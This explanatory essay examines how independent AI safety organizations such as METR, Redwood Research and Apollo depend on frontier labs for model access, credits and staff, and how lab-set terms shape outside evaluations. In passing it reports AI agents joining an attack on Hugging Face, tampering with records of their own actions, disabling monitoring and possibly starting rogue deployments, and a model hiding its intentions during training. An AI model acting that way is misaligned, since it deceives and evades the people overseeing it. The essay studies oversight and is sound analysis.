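# How independent AI safety organizations depend on frontier labs for access, money and staff

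## What would make an AI safety group independent of the labs?

Independent AI safety organizations are nonprofits, university groups and outside evaluators that study the dangers of advanced AI and are not owned by any developer of the most capable models. They test models for dangerous abilities, investigate accidents, design methods for keeping AI systems under human control and collect data on the industry. Most of them also work closely with the companies they study, known as frontier labs, because those companies hold the models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce.

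### The labs and the groups outside them

In 2025, OpenAI finished restructuring its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. A nonprofit still oversees the business and was to receive shares worth roughly $130 billion, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) lists Google DeepMind and Meta as for-profit companies.

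The organizations on the other side are much smaller. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer, can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Redwood Research studies the risk that powerful AI systems purposefully act against their developers, according to its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*. It introduced the field of "AI control", which designs safeguards meant to work even if the model tries to get round them. Charity Navigator's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists it as a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. Epoch AI, also a 501(c)(3), began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on AI models. Its work now includes benchmarks, forecasts, and databases of chips and data centers, according to its *Making sense of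 AI*.

Apollo Research specializes in AI scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend (*About Apollo*). Until this year it was a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to others. In January Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation with venture investors, because it expected demand for its evaluations to outgrow what a nonprofit could serve. Apollo now has the same legal form as Anthropic, so legal form alone does little to establish whether a safety group is independent.

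University groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, are usually not separate legal entities, so the university employs their staff and receives their grants. Grantmakers pay for much of the work outside the labs. They include private foundations such as the Packard Foundation, pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants.

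### Why not simply build a safer lab?

Some people who worry about AI think they can do the most good by building frontier models themselves. A company at the frontier encounters new capabilities first, attracts researchers who want to work on the best systems, and can raise money for large-scale computing. Opponents reply that this money ties the company to investors and computing suppliers who expect a return, so a lab with cautious founders ends up competing and lobbying like its rivals. An outside group sells no frontier models, so it loses no sales by publishing a finding that delays one.

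METR argues that the world needs early warnings backed by evidence, because events could move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger is obvious. Those warnings require visibility into AI development and independent institutions able to analyze what they see. Bommasani and colleagues, writing at the request of California's governor, reached a compatible view under the motto "trust but verify" and recommended legal protection for outside evaluators. But the labs control that visibility, so a safety group that doesn't build its own lab needs the labs' help from the start.

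### A test for dependence

In ordinary speech "dependence" covers almost any tie. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, a paper in sociology, gave the word a stricter meaning. He argued that power is a property of a relation between two parties, so that it makes no sense to call someone powerful without saying over whom. The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

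A safety group's dependence on a lab grows with how much the group has invested in goals that the lab can help or hinder. It shrinks as those goals become easier to reach elsewhere, taking into account what the group would lose by switching. This dependence gives the lab power over the group even if the lab never uses it, and that power becomes visible only when the lab demands something the group would rather refuse. A cordial relationship with no threat on record is therefore no evidence that the lab lacks power.

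Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, took the idea into the study of organizations. Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, a university lecture, lists the factors they named, and these make up the test:

- **Need.** How large a share of the organization's inputs the resource makes up, and whether the organization could keep working without it.
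- **Control.** How freely the supplier can decide who gets the resource. Every organization needs electricity, but the power company cannot simply refuse to sell it.
- **Substitutes.** Whether the organization could get the same thing from someone else, at what cost and how soon.

As Nienhüser (2008) explains in *Resource Dependence Theory*, a resource may account for a tiny part of an organization's total costs and still be critical if the organization would stop functioning without it.

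Such a test measures how exposed a group is to pressure. Showing that the group has given in takes separate evidence. Nienhüser reviewed the empirical work and judged resource dependence theory well confirmed, but he also found that Pfeffer and Salancik never worked out when an organization gives in to pressure and when it resists. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, add that the early evidence on mergers and shared directors came from whole industries, and a pattern across industries need not hold for any single firm.

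### The test on an invented group

Millrace, a hypothetical nonprofit, has sixteen staff and resources worth $6 million a year. It publishes three reports a year on whether AI agents hide what they are doing. Two of them rely on one company, Lab A, for early access to a model before its public release and for the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, which labs often hide from outside users. Lab A also gives Millrace API credits, which are free use of its models through their programming interface.

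| Resource | Yearly value | Share | Who can withdraw it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant from one foundation | $3.6 million | 60% | The foundation, when the two-year grant ends |
| Gifts from forty donors | $1.2 million | 20% | Each donor, in any year |
| Contract to test Lab A's models | $0.6 million | 10% | Lab A, when the contract ends |
| API credits from Lab A, at list price | $0.6 million | 10% | Lab A, at any time |
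| Early access and chain of thought from Lab A | Not in the accounts | 0% | Lab A, at any time |

Access is Millrace's worst dependency, though it has no monetary value in the accounts. Without it, Millrace could not produce two of the three reports. Lab A alone decides whether to grant it. Testing another lab's model would not answer a question about Lab A's, and the public version becomes available only after Lab A has decided to release it. Millrace could still develop its methods on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but it could say nothing about the system that prompted the question. The need for access may also be growing. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught failures such as that summer's attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the problems arose much earlier in development.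 It concluded that outside testers need the same access as employees. Apollo sells this kind of evaluation, so it has a stake in the conclusion, but its point about timing does not depend on that interest.

Money is different, because any donor could replace what Lab A provides. If Lab A ended both the contract and the credits, Millrace would have to find $1.2 million, which would include buying at list price the model use it now gets free. That is the cost of four or five posts at an average of $275,000 each, and losing it would hurt the group but not close it. Losing the foundation's $3.6 million probably would.

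So Millrace depends on the foundation for money far more than on the lab, and real groups can show the same pattern. In Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, grants from Coefficient Giving add up to about $47.8 million, around 96% of the total for donations listed with an amount. The list leaves out gifts below $70,000 and consulting income. The terms of the funding matter too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026), a study of who controls the resources behind AI evaluations, treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, because the funder cannot take it back at will. It treats credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. This distinction seems right until the grant comes up for renewal, when the foundation can again decide whether to fund the group.

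Staff are an intermediate case. Suppose three of Millrace's sixteen people can design its hardest tests, and each could earn several times as much at a lab. If two left, Millrace might manage one report a year until it had trained successors. Millrace badly needs these researchers and can't replace them quickly, but no single lab controls the supply, because researchers choose where to work and universities and other nonprofits want them too. Emerson noted that an employee with other offers readily available depends less on the present employer. Millrace therefore needs its three experts more than they need it, and the labs benefit from that without having to do anything.

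Having plenty of one resource does not make up for lacking another. Millrace could double its donations and still be unable to buy access to an unreleased model.

### Dependence, conflict of interest, capture and cooperation

Arguments about independence often run these four together, and the awkward cases are the ones that pull them apart.

A safety group can depend on labs without taking their money. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier labs, but labs have given it access and what it calls "significant free tokens" (the units in which labs meter model use). Donors could in principle replace the tokens but not the access, so METR's list of funders would not show its most important tie to the labs.

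A conflict of interest is a stake or tie that could bias a judgment, whether or not it does. Epoch AI publishes data and forecasts about the semiconductor and AI industry while investing part of its funds in that industry's stocks, within a diversified portfolio. The holdings create little dependence, because they give no lab power over Epoch, but they do create a conflict, because Epoch's reserves grow when the industry prospers. Epoch discloses the holdings and says that gains would give it more capacity in the scenarios where its work matters most. Disclosure lets readers take the conflict into account but does not remove it, and the conflict proves nothing about the quality of Epoch's data.

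Capture means that a body meant to check an industry has come to serve it, and it is hard to establish. Suppose that over three years a safety group called Millrace drops its tests for deception, which embarrassed Lab A, and moves to subjects the lab finds useful. Nobody at Lab A asked for the change, and Millrace's staff sincerely believe the new subjects matter more. This could be what Emerson called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that meeting the stronger party's demands hurts less, while the imbalance between them stays the same. An outsider could not tell this from an honest change of mind by looking only at Millrace's list of publications. Showing capture would take a comparison, for instance with similar groups that never had access to the lab.

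Ordinary cooperation can look like dependence. Redwood Research advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and it worked with Anthropic on an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude sometimes hid its intentions during training. It has also published a post questioning whether Google DeepMind trains its models on their chain of thought, and another criticizing how OpenAI handles agents that disable monitoring. A group that criticizes a company it advises is at least free to do so in those instances, but outsiders can't check whether it has held back other criticism.

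### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors have long faced a version of this problem, since the companies they inspect pay them. The profession distinguishes independence in fact, meaning the client does not influence the auditor's judgment, from independence in appearance, meaning a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have no reason to doubt that independence. Epoch may well be independent in fact about the AI industry, even though its stocks make it appear less so. Millrace could have lost independence in fact after its drift even if its accounts were spotless.

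Rules mostly help a group appear independent, because outsiders can check them. METR, for example, bars donations from lab employees. Apollo Research reserved two "mission seats" on its board, one of them for when the board grows, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Adan and colleagues set a demanding standard for independence in fact. Evaluators must be able to exercise their own judgment and report findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their infrastructure. They must also be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep going over time. An honest group that can never rerun a test falls short, which seems harsh on the group but fair to anyone relying on its results.

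A group can also fail without anyone in it behaving badly. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, coined the term "dependence corruption" to describe American politics, where candidates need a few campaign funders and come to listen to them more than to anyone else. The University of Chicago Magazine reported from his lectures that this involves no bribe and is not illegal or even necessarily unethical. The harm is that an institution meant to answer to one party has come to rely on another. Lessig extended the idea of institutional corruption to finance, the media and academia.

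Lessig's concept applies fairly easily to safety research. An outside evaluator is supposed to serve the public, but if its next project requires a lab's permission, it also has reason to please the lab. Adan and colleagues describe a similar mechanism, which the researcher Meredith Whittaker called structural capture: researchers who rely on industry infrastructure feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. Whether they give way is an empirical question, and identifying the pressure does not show that it changed any particular finding.

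### What the labs need from outsiders

Emerson's equations cover dependence in both directions, and a safety group has some power of its own. Davis and Cobb illustrate mutual dependence with General Motors, which could not easily get car bodies in volume from anyone but Fisher Body, while Fisher had no other buyer of comparable size. Labs want expertise and credibility from outside groups. An outsider's assurance that a model is safe carries more weight than the company's own, but only while people believe the outsider was free to reach the opposite conclusion. A lab that pressed its evaluators too hard would therefore undermine the credibility it wanted from them.

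Lab A still depends less on Millrace than Millrace does on Lab A. Lab A can turn to another evaluator or rely on its own staff, while Millrace has no other source for Lab A's unreleased model. Under Emerson's theory, this gap can narrow if the lab comes to value the evaluator's work more or loses its alternatives. Public alarm can make a lab value outside evaluators more. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated what OpenAI's agents had done, work that OpenAI could not have done as credibly by itself. Evaluators could limit a lab's alternatives by agreeing to refuse the same terms.

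Labs can also respond to outside pressure through co-optation. Davis and Cobb describe this as an organization inviting a representative of whoever constrains it onto its board, "trading sovereignty for support". A lab that gives its critics a board seat or a desk in its offices accepts some scrutiny, and the critics gain an interest in the lab's survival.

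## What do outside researchers need from the labs' models, and on what terms do they get it?

Access to a model comes in degrees. Security testers have long distinguished "black-box" testing, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs, from "white-box" testing, where the tester can also inspect the system's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies these terms to AI and adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how a company built and deployed a system, such as its training data, source code and internal test results. Many levels of access fall between black-box and white-box, such as an interface that also returns the probability the model assigned to each word.

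### The public interface

Anyone with a payment card in a supported country can buy basic access to a lab's models. A researcher opens an account, pays by the token and sends the model questions through a chat window or the programming interface (API), which lets a script send thousands. This is enough to run standard test sets, write attacks by hand, search for attacks automatically by trial and error, and try attacks developed on another model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many flaws that outsiders found in released models, including a wide range of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

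A lab sets the price of its models, the countries where they are available and what the interface returns, and it can change any of these. *Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers now get higher AI Studio limits* (9to5Google, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Google had slowly been curtailing the generous free use of AI Studio, its browser tool for trying out Gemini models. Google's guide for academics, *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*, once pointed them to word probabilities and to fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on one's own examples. The June 2026 version, as copied by Tech Dev Notes (2026), mentions neither. A lab also decides when to retire a model, and outsiders then can't repeat tests on it unless the lab makes an exception.

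Every account also comes with terms of service, which generally forbid users to elicit harmful output. Much safety research consists of doing this, and the lab can close an account that breaks the terms.

### Free credits

Credits lower the price of the public interface but give no access beyond it. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) both put the usual award at $1,000 or less. Google gives credits through its Gemini Academic Program.

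| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months | $1,000, more in rare cases | No amount on the program page; higher rate limits included |
| Who can apply | Researchers at academic or other research organizations, and nonprofits that do research | Researchers on AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Faculty, staff and PhD students at academic institutions or academic research organizations |
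| Review | Every three months | First Monday of each month | Monthly |
| Models | Publicly available ones | Standard ones, without fine-tuning | Gemini models in the API |
| Conditions | Usage policies still apply; appeal possible after a suspension | Usage Policy still applies; no reply to unsuccessful applicants | Google can remove access and credits at its discretion |

A doctoral student can do useful work with $1,000 in credits, but that is very little for a safety group like Millrace, the invented nonprofit that gets $600,000 a year in credits from one lab. Credits on that scale come from a separate arrangement with the company, so unlike the standard programs, they depend on a relationship with it. Google's affiliation rule seems to exclude an independent nonprofit such as METR, unless Google counts it as an academic research organization. OpenAI's credits belong to the approved account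 and institution, so a researcher who changes universities has to apply again.

The programs also steer research a little. Anthropic gives these credits only for topics it considers important. OpenAI publishes a list of areas of interest, but it includes an "other" category and invites different questions. Researchers can still pay to study something else, but for those without other money, the company's priorities determine which projects they can afford.

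The labs have been more generous to scientists who use AI than to people who study it. The University of British Columbia's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025) reports that successful applicants could receive up to $20,000 in credits, twenty times Anthropic's usual award for safety research. Anthropic (2026) describes the program's focus as biology and the life sciences. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), published in July, announced free use of its frontier models for 100,000 researchers at selected academic institutions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reported that the program starts with 10,000 users and belongs to a $250 million initiative. The gap may reflect demand rather than wariness of safety research, since Anthropic says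 that it receives thousands of applications for its safety credits each month, and smaller awards let it support more applicants. Still, a safety group can't count on these programs for anything large.

Google also offers credits for its cloud computing service, where researchers can run their own models. Google's *Application guidelines* allow PhD students up to $1,000 a year, and faculty and postdoctoral researchers one award of up to $5,000. Google's *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs* require recipients to declare that the credits will not harm Google's current or future ability to do business with their institution. The clause probably addresses public bodies' rules on gifts from suppliers, but it still ties a university's purchasing to its staff's research support.

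Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding and model access they relied on reached partial independence at most. The sample is small and covers only projects with enough public documentation, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

### Rate limits, and what a large investigation costs

A rate limit caps how much an account can send in a given time. Someone testing a few hundred prompts will hardly notice it, but it can stop a study of AI agents, because an agent's record may be extremely long and a study may need hundreds of these records. Researchers with OpenAI credits must request higher limits separately, and those on the free tier must first register a payment card.

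Three METR investigators spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that they used about $400,000 in free API credits. They could not read about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files in that time, so they handed much of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI raised their rate limits for the second and third visits.

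To see what this would mean for a small group, assume a nonprofit with ten staff who cost $275,000 each, the average used for Millrace, plus $250,000 for rent, lawyers and everything else. Its budget is then

10 × $275,000 + $250,000 = $3,000,000

and $400,000 is about 13% of that. In an average six days the group spends about $49,000 on all its work, so the model use alone would cost eight times as much as running the organization for the same period. If its staff cost only $150,000 each, the share rises to about 23%. Three such investigations a year would take 40% of the larger budget. The standard grants are no help here. The bill equals 400 awards of $1,000, and a group that won one at every quarterly OpenAI review would need a hundred years to collect them.

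The $400,000 measures what METR used, and serving the model presumably cost OpenAI less. Donors could have paid for this usage, as with METR's other free tokens, but they could not have supplied the transcripts. Because the free credits were for GPT-5.6 Sol, however, the investigators used one of the models that OpenAI had run in the experiments under investigation. METR reported that its automated search missed some cases of agents tampering with their records, and attributed this mostly to the complexity of the tampering. A group with its own money could at least ask to check the results with another company's model, though the lab would have to agree to show that model confidential transcripts.

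### Models that don't refuse, and models before release

Refusals make it hard to measure what a model can do. If a model refuses to plan a cyberattack, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or is only refusing, and someone who finds a jailbreak may get past a refusal. Testers therefore want a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without refusing, or they want the lab to switch off the filters around the model. As Longpre and colleagues point out, an outsider using the public interface often can't tell whether an answer was stopped by a filter on the input, the model itself or the user interface.

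Only the lab can supply such a version, and it has good reason to be cautious, because this is the version criminals would most want. Google let outside groups testing Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 turn its safety filters down or off. The standard credit programs don't offer this. Anthropic has an internal process for exempting its employees' close collaborators from the Usage Policy, but the exemption protects the researcher's account and does not change the model.

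Early access lets a tester find a problem while the lab can still delay the release or change the model. Anthropic offers access to non-public models only through what it calls "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", which are separate from its researcher program. The lab chooses the partners, sets the dates and can decline to renew the arrangement for its next model.

Early access also restricts what the evaluator can say. METR gives each non-public model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's output. It tells staff not to comment on labs on the basis of non-public information, and warns them against even confirming that METR lacks access to something, since that also reveals information. These rules are sensible for anyone trusted with a company's secrets, but they leave the people with the best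 view of the industry less free to talk about it than an outsider with no access. Staff may still discuss specific points supported by public information, and METR can make broader statements in its official communications.

### Chains of thought, weights and training data

A model's raw chain of thought can show why it acted when its final answer may not. The OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face often wrote in their reasoning that it was out of scope for their task. Some altered the record of their own actions, and METR found such alterations, all of them small-scale tests, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An investigator who saw only the visible actions could have missed both facts. Labs control who sees this material and how much of it outsiders can publish. METR's private report used over a hundred raw snippets, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed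 it to publish only thirty. METR paraphrased the others.

Weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. With them, a researcher can do three things that the public interface does not allow:

- **Use gradients to find attacks.** A gradient measures how a small change in the input would change the output, so the search for a failure has a direction and doesn't rely on guesswork.
- **Study the model's internal activity.** Interpretability researchers try to trace a behavior to the mechanisms that produce it.
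- **Fine-tune the model.** Further training can bring out a dangerous ability that the original training only suppressed.

Labs guard weights closely because anyone who copies them has the product. Casper and colleagues propose a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. They suggest special interfaces, secure rooms and legal agreements like those that auditors in other industries accept. Commercial fine-tuning services provide a small part of this access. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, no model in that interface has supported fine-tuning since May 2025, although Google's cloud platform still offered it. Anthropic's researcher program does not cover fine-tuning, and the company refers people to a preview on Amazon's cloud.

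With training data and development records, researchers can check whether a model learned an unwanted behavior from a particular dataset, or whether its test scores are high because the test questions were in its training data. The Hugging Face investigation did not cover how the agents' behavior arose in training or how to correct it. This was not among the seven questions OpenAI and METR had agreed on.

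These forms of access do not always build on each other. Weights let a researcher run a model but not inspect its training data, and the data alone isn't enough to run it. METR read the reasoning of the main model in the Hugging Face attack but could not send it questions, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

### Is the public interface enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which lets testers only query a model and see its outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss failures that appear only under unusual conditions, such as a backdoor that a particular phrase triggers. They also can't separate the model's behavior from the effect of its filters. A developer that knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it and leave the underlying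 flaw in place. Explanations of a model's behavior that draw only on its outputs are often unreliable. Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, when publicly known outside audits relied mainly on black-box access and limited documentation. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which has a commercial stake in deeper access, but anyone can check which methods need gradients, which black-box access doesn't provide.

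While lobbying over the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for the public interface. It argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because this yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, works for any kind of model and is easy to repeat. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

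The two papers mostly agree, since a minimum need not be sufficient. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations that Adan and colleagues cite, similarly requires at least open-ended querying and treats access to the model's internals as the ideal. The guarantee of faithfulness is harder to accept, because it fits a chatbot that answers one question at a time better than an agent that can tamper with the record of what it did. Black-box testing may well be the best method for a question such as "does this product give medical advice that differs by race?", because the harm comes from the answers. But outputs alone are weak evidence on the question that worries most safety groups, which is whether a model behaves well only because it expects a test.

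Casper and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose their access and methods. Disclosure takes little effort and would stop a lab from presenting a week of prompting as a full inspection.

### The safe harbor letter

Researchers take a risk even when they test a model through its public interface. According to the Federation of American Scientists, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking AI companies to protect independent evaluation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* announced the letter, and Longpre and colleagues wrote the accompanying paper.

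Researchers have reported account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, an image-generation company, had the most known cases. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing whether its system reproduced copyrighted images. Replacing accounts could cost hundreds of dollars. Researchers also feared lawsuits under American laws against unauthorized computer access and breaking digital locks. In response, some chose milder subjects or shared results only with personal contacts.

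The paper acknowledges that its evidence is limited. Much of it comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and they withheld details of most suspensions to protect the people involved. Their sample also leaves out everyone who was deterred from doing such research, so it could understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it. The paper also notes that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly.

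DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's two requests. One was a legal safe harbor, a promise by companies not to take legal action against researchers who work in good faith and follow established rules for reporting flaws. The other was fairer access, with independent reviewers judging applications so that companies don't suspend researchers who follow the rules. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse under their accounts.

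A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so under the proposal protection would depend on conduct, judged afterwards. Anyone who broke the law, or who published a dangerous flaw without giving the company time to fix it, usually 90 days, would have no protection. The people who proposed this concede that it is harder to tell researchers from attackers before suspending an account, which is why they also wanted a transparent appeals process.

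The labs have moved some way since then:

- **OpenAI** extended its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found its scope ambiguous. In 2026 its usage policies still bind researchers in its access program, and those who think it suspended them in error can appeal.
- **Anthropic** runs a bug bounty that rewards people for finding jailbreaks. It still applies its normal enforcement to researchers with credits, and its exemption for close collaborators has to start with an Anthropic employee. In 2024 applicants could email the company and expect an answer within a few business days, according to Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes*. They now fill in a form and hear back only if they succeed.
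- **Google** keeps the right to withdraw academic access and credits at its discretion, a condition that leaves a researcher with little to appeal to.

All three companies still judge the applications themselves, despite the request for independent reviewers. Longpre and colleagues complained in 2024 of a strong impression that knowing OpenAI staff helped people get access. Anthropic's exemption makes that kind of advantage a written rule. This is better than granting it privately, but critics without contacts at the company still can't use it. The legal protection that Bommasani and colleagues recommend would not depend on each company's goodwill.

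### Can open-weight models replace access?

Open-weight models are the main way around these restrictions. A researcher who downloads one can run gradient-based attacks, study its internals, fine-tune away its refusals and repeat an experiment years later on the same model. There is also no account for the lab to suspend. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that this was one reason so much outside testing focused on Meta's Llama models.

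This independence is not complete, because some licenses set conditions. The license for Llama 2 ended the right to use the model for anyone who relied on its output in intellectual property litigation. Large models also need expensive hardware, and a researcher who rents it may end up paying Google, whose $5,000 cloud award would cover little of the cost. But a group can move to another cloud company, whereas it can't change suppliers when it needs a particular closed model.

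The strongest open-weight models still trail the strongest closed ones in late 2026, and how much this matters depends on the research question. Researchers studying how training can make a model deceptive can learn a great deal from a weaker model, provided the mechanism is the same. But they can't give early warning of a dangerous new ability by studying only open models, because the closed ones will probably have had it for a while by the time an open model does.

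Even with no gap between open and closed models, a flaw found in an open model might not exist in a closed one, because labs train their models on different data with different methods. Researchers can check for some of these flaws by developing an attack on an open model and trying it on a closed model through the public interface, but this works only for flaws that show up in the output. Open weights also usually come without the training data, so researchers can't tell from the weights where a behavior came from.

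Open-weight models can't replace a lab's own records when researchers are investigating a particular event. METR could not have used them to learn why OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, because the answer was in transcripts that only OpenAI held.

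## What happens when evaluators work inside a lab on the lab's terms?

OpenAI set conditions when it shared its transcripts of the Hugging Face attack with METR. An evaluator who needs records that only a lab holds has to accept the lab's terms on what to examine, how long to stay and what to publish. METR has negotiated such terms since 2023 and has described many of them publicly.

METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments up to September 2026, and METR labels 19 of them partnerships with the company involved. The other three cover open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could test without the developers' help. METR accepts no payment for its assessments.

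### Pilots that METR would not call audits

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. By March 2023 the team had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI supplied several versions of GPT-4 but not the one it released, and the testers could not fine-tune any of them. The released model could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, improving on two of the earlier versions' limitations. OpenAI acknowledged this in its system card, the document a lab publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. It added that a reliable judgment would require testers to evaluate the final model and do their own fine-tuning.

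Non-disclosure agreements covered all of this work. METR later explained that it had neither a right nor a responsibility to report its findings to anyone outside the labs, and that nobody formally expected those findings to influence a release. It asked people not to call the work an audit, describing it as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. METR issued the clarification because some people had assumed otherwise, and a lab benefits from that assumption without having to say anything false.

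Some later evaluations were published only after the company had approved the text. In a footnote to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR mentions earlier arrangements that "required us to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval". METR does not name the reports there, and they could be any of the evaluations it published with companies before 2026, from GPT-4o in August 2024 through GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

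A company with the right to approve a report can hold back all of it or bargain over its wording, while a company with only the right to redact can remove just the non-public information. But when evaluators investigate a lab's internal records, almost everything worth reporting may be non-public, so redaction could remove most of the findings.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 METR tried another arrangement with Anthropic, in which the company writes an assessment of its own risks and METR reviews it. The first review, in October 2025, covered sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) found the evidence clearly presented and reasonably complete. It also judged Anthropic's redactions in the public version justified on balance and accurately marked. Both organizations revised their documents several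 times during the process, and METR described the changes in an appendix.

This kind of review tests the company's argument against evidence the company provides, so it can find weaknesses in the argument but would probably miss something important that the company left out.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed with parts of it. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but called several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, so part of its confidence came from evidence that anyone could see.

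The May 2026 review was harsher. Anthropic had assessed the risks of AI systems automating its research, relying partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR (2026) concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It criticized the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and how little detail respondents were asked for, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of a substantial speed-up in AI research.

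Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards. METR's *Updates* lists two reviews of Anthropic's next risk report, published on October 20 and November 5, 2026. This is good evidence that METR did not lose access because of an unfavorable verdict. But it comes from only one company, and a lab can tolerate criticism of its reasoning more easily than disclosure of something dangerous it had kept private.

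### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to stop.

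METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies also had what METR called an option to exit silently. Until a company had approved the release of any of its information, it could withdraw for any reason, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. The option presumably made it easier to persuade companies to join. It also means readers can't tell from the published report, which names four companies, whether a fifth joined, disliked its private report and left.

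Companies could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. To address this, METR puts a redaction summary statement at the top of a report, a sentence on whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions. For this report, METR stated that none of the companies had, except where noted. The statement is useful because it makes METR accountable for the claim, but METR decides what counts as important and called this a subjective judgment. It acknowledged that the published report lacks a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not mention every removal.

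In the same footnote, METR explained how its relationships with the companies had affected the work. It offered the silent exit partly for their sake and objected only to redactions that cleared a relatively high bar. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out claims that would have embarrassed a company, reasoning that it could not solidly defend them and that its main assessment depended little on them.

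The last of these admissions matters least, because any careful author drops claims that can't be defended. The missing comparisons matter more, because a government or a customer would want to know which of the four companies was the least safe. METR still stood by its conclusions, and said that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

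A reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation," as Emerson's theory would predict. METR still got better publishing terms here than in some of its earlier work with single companies, perhaps partly because a report covering four companies could go ahead without one of them, so each has less bargaining power.

### Testing the monitors from inside

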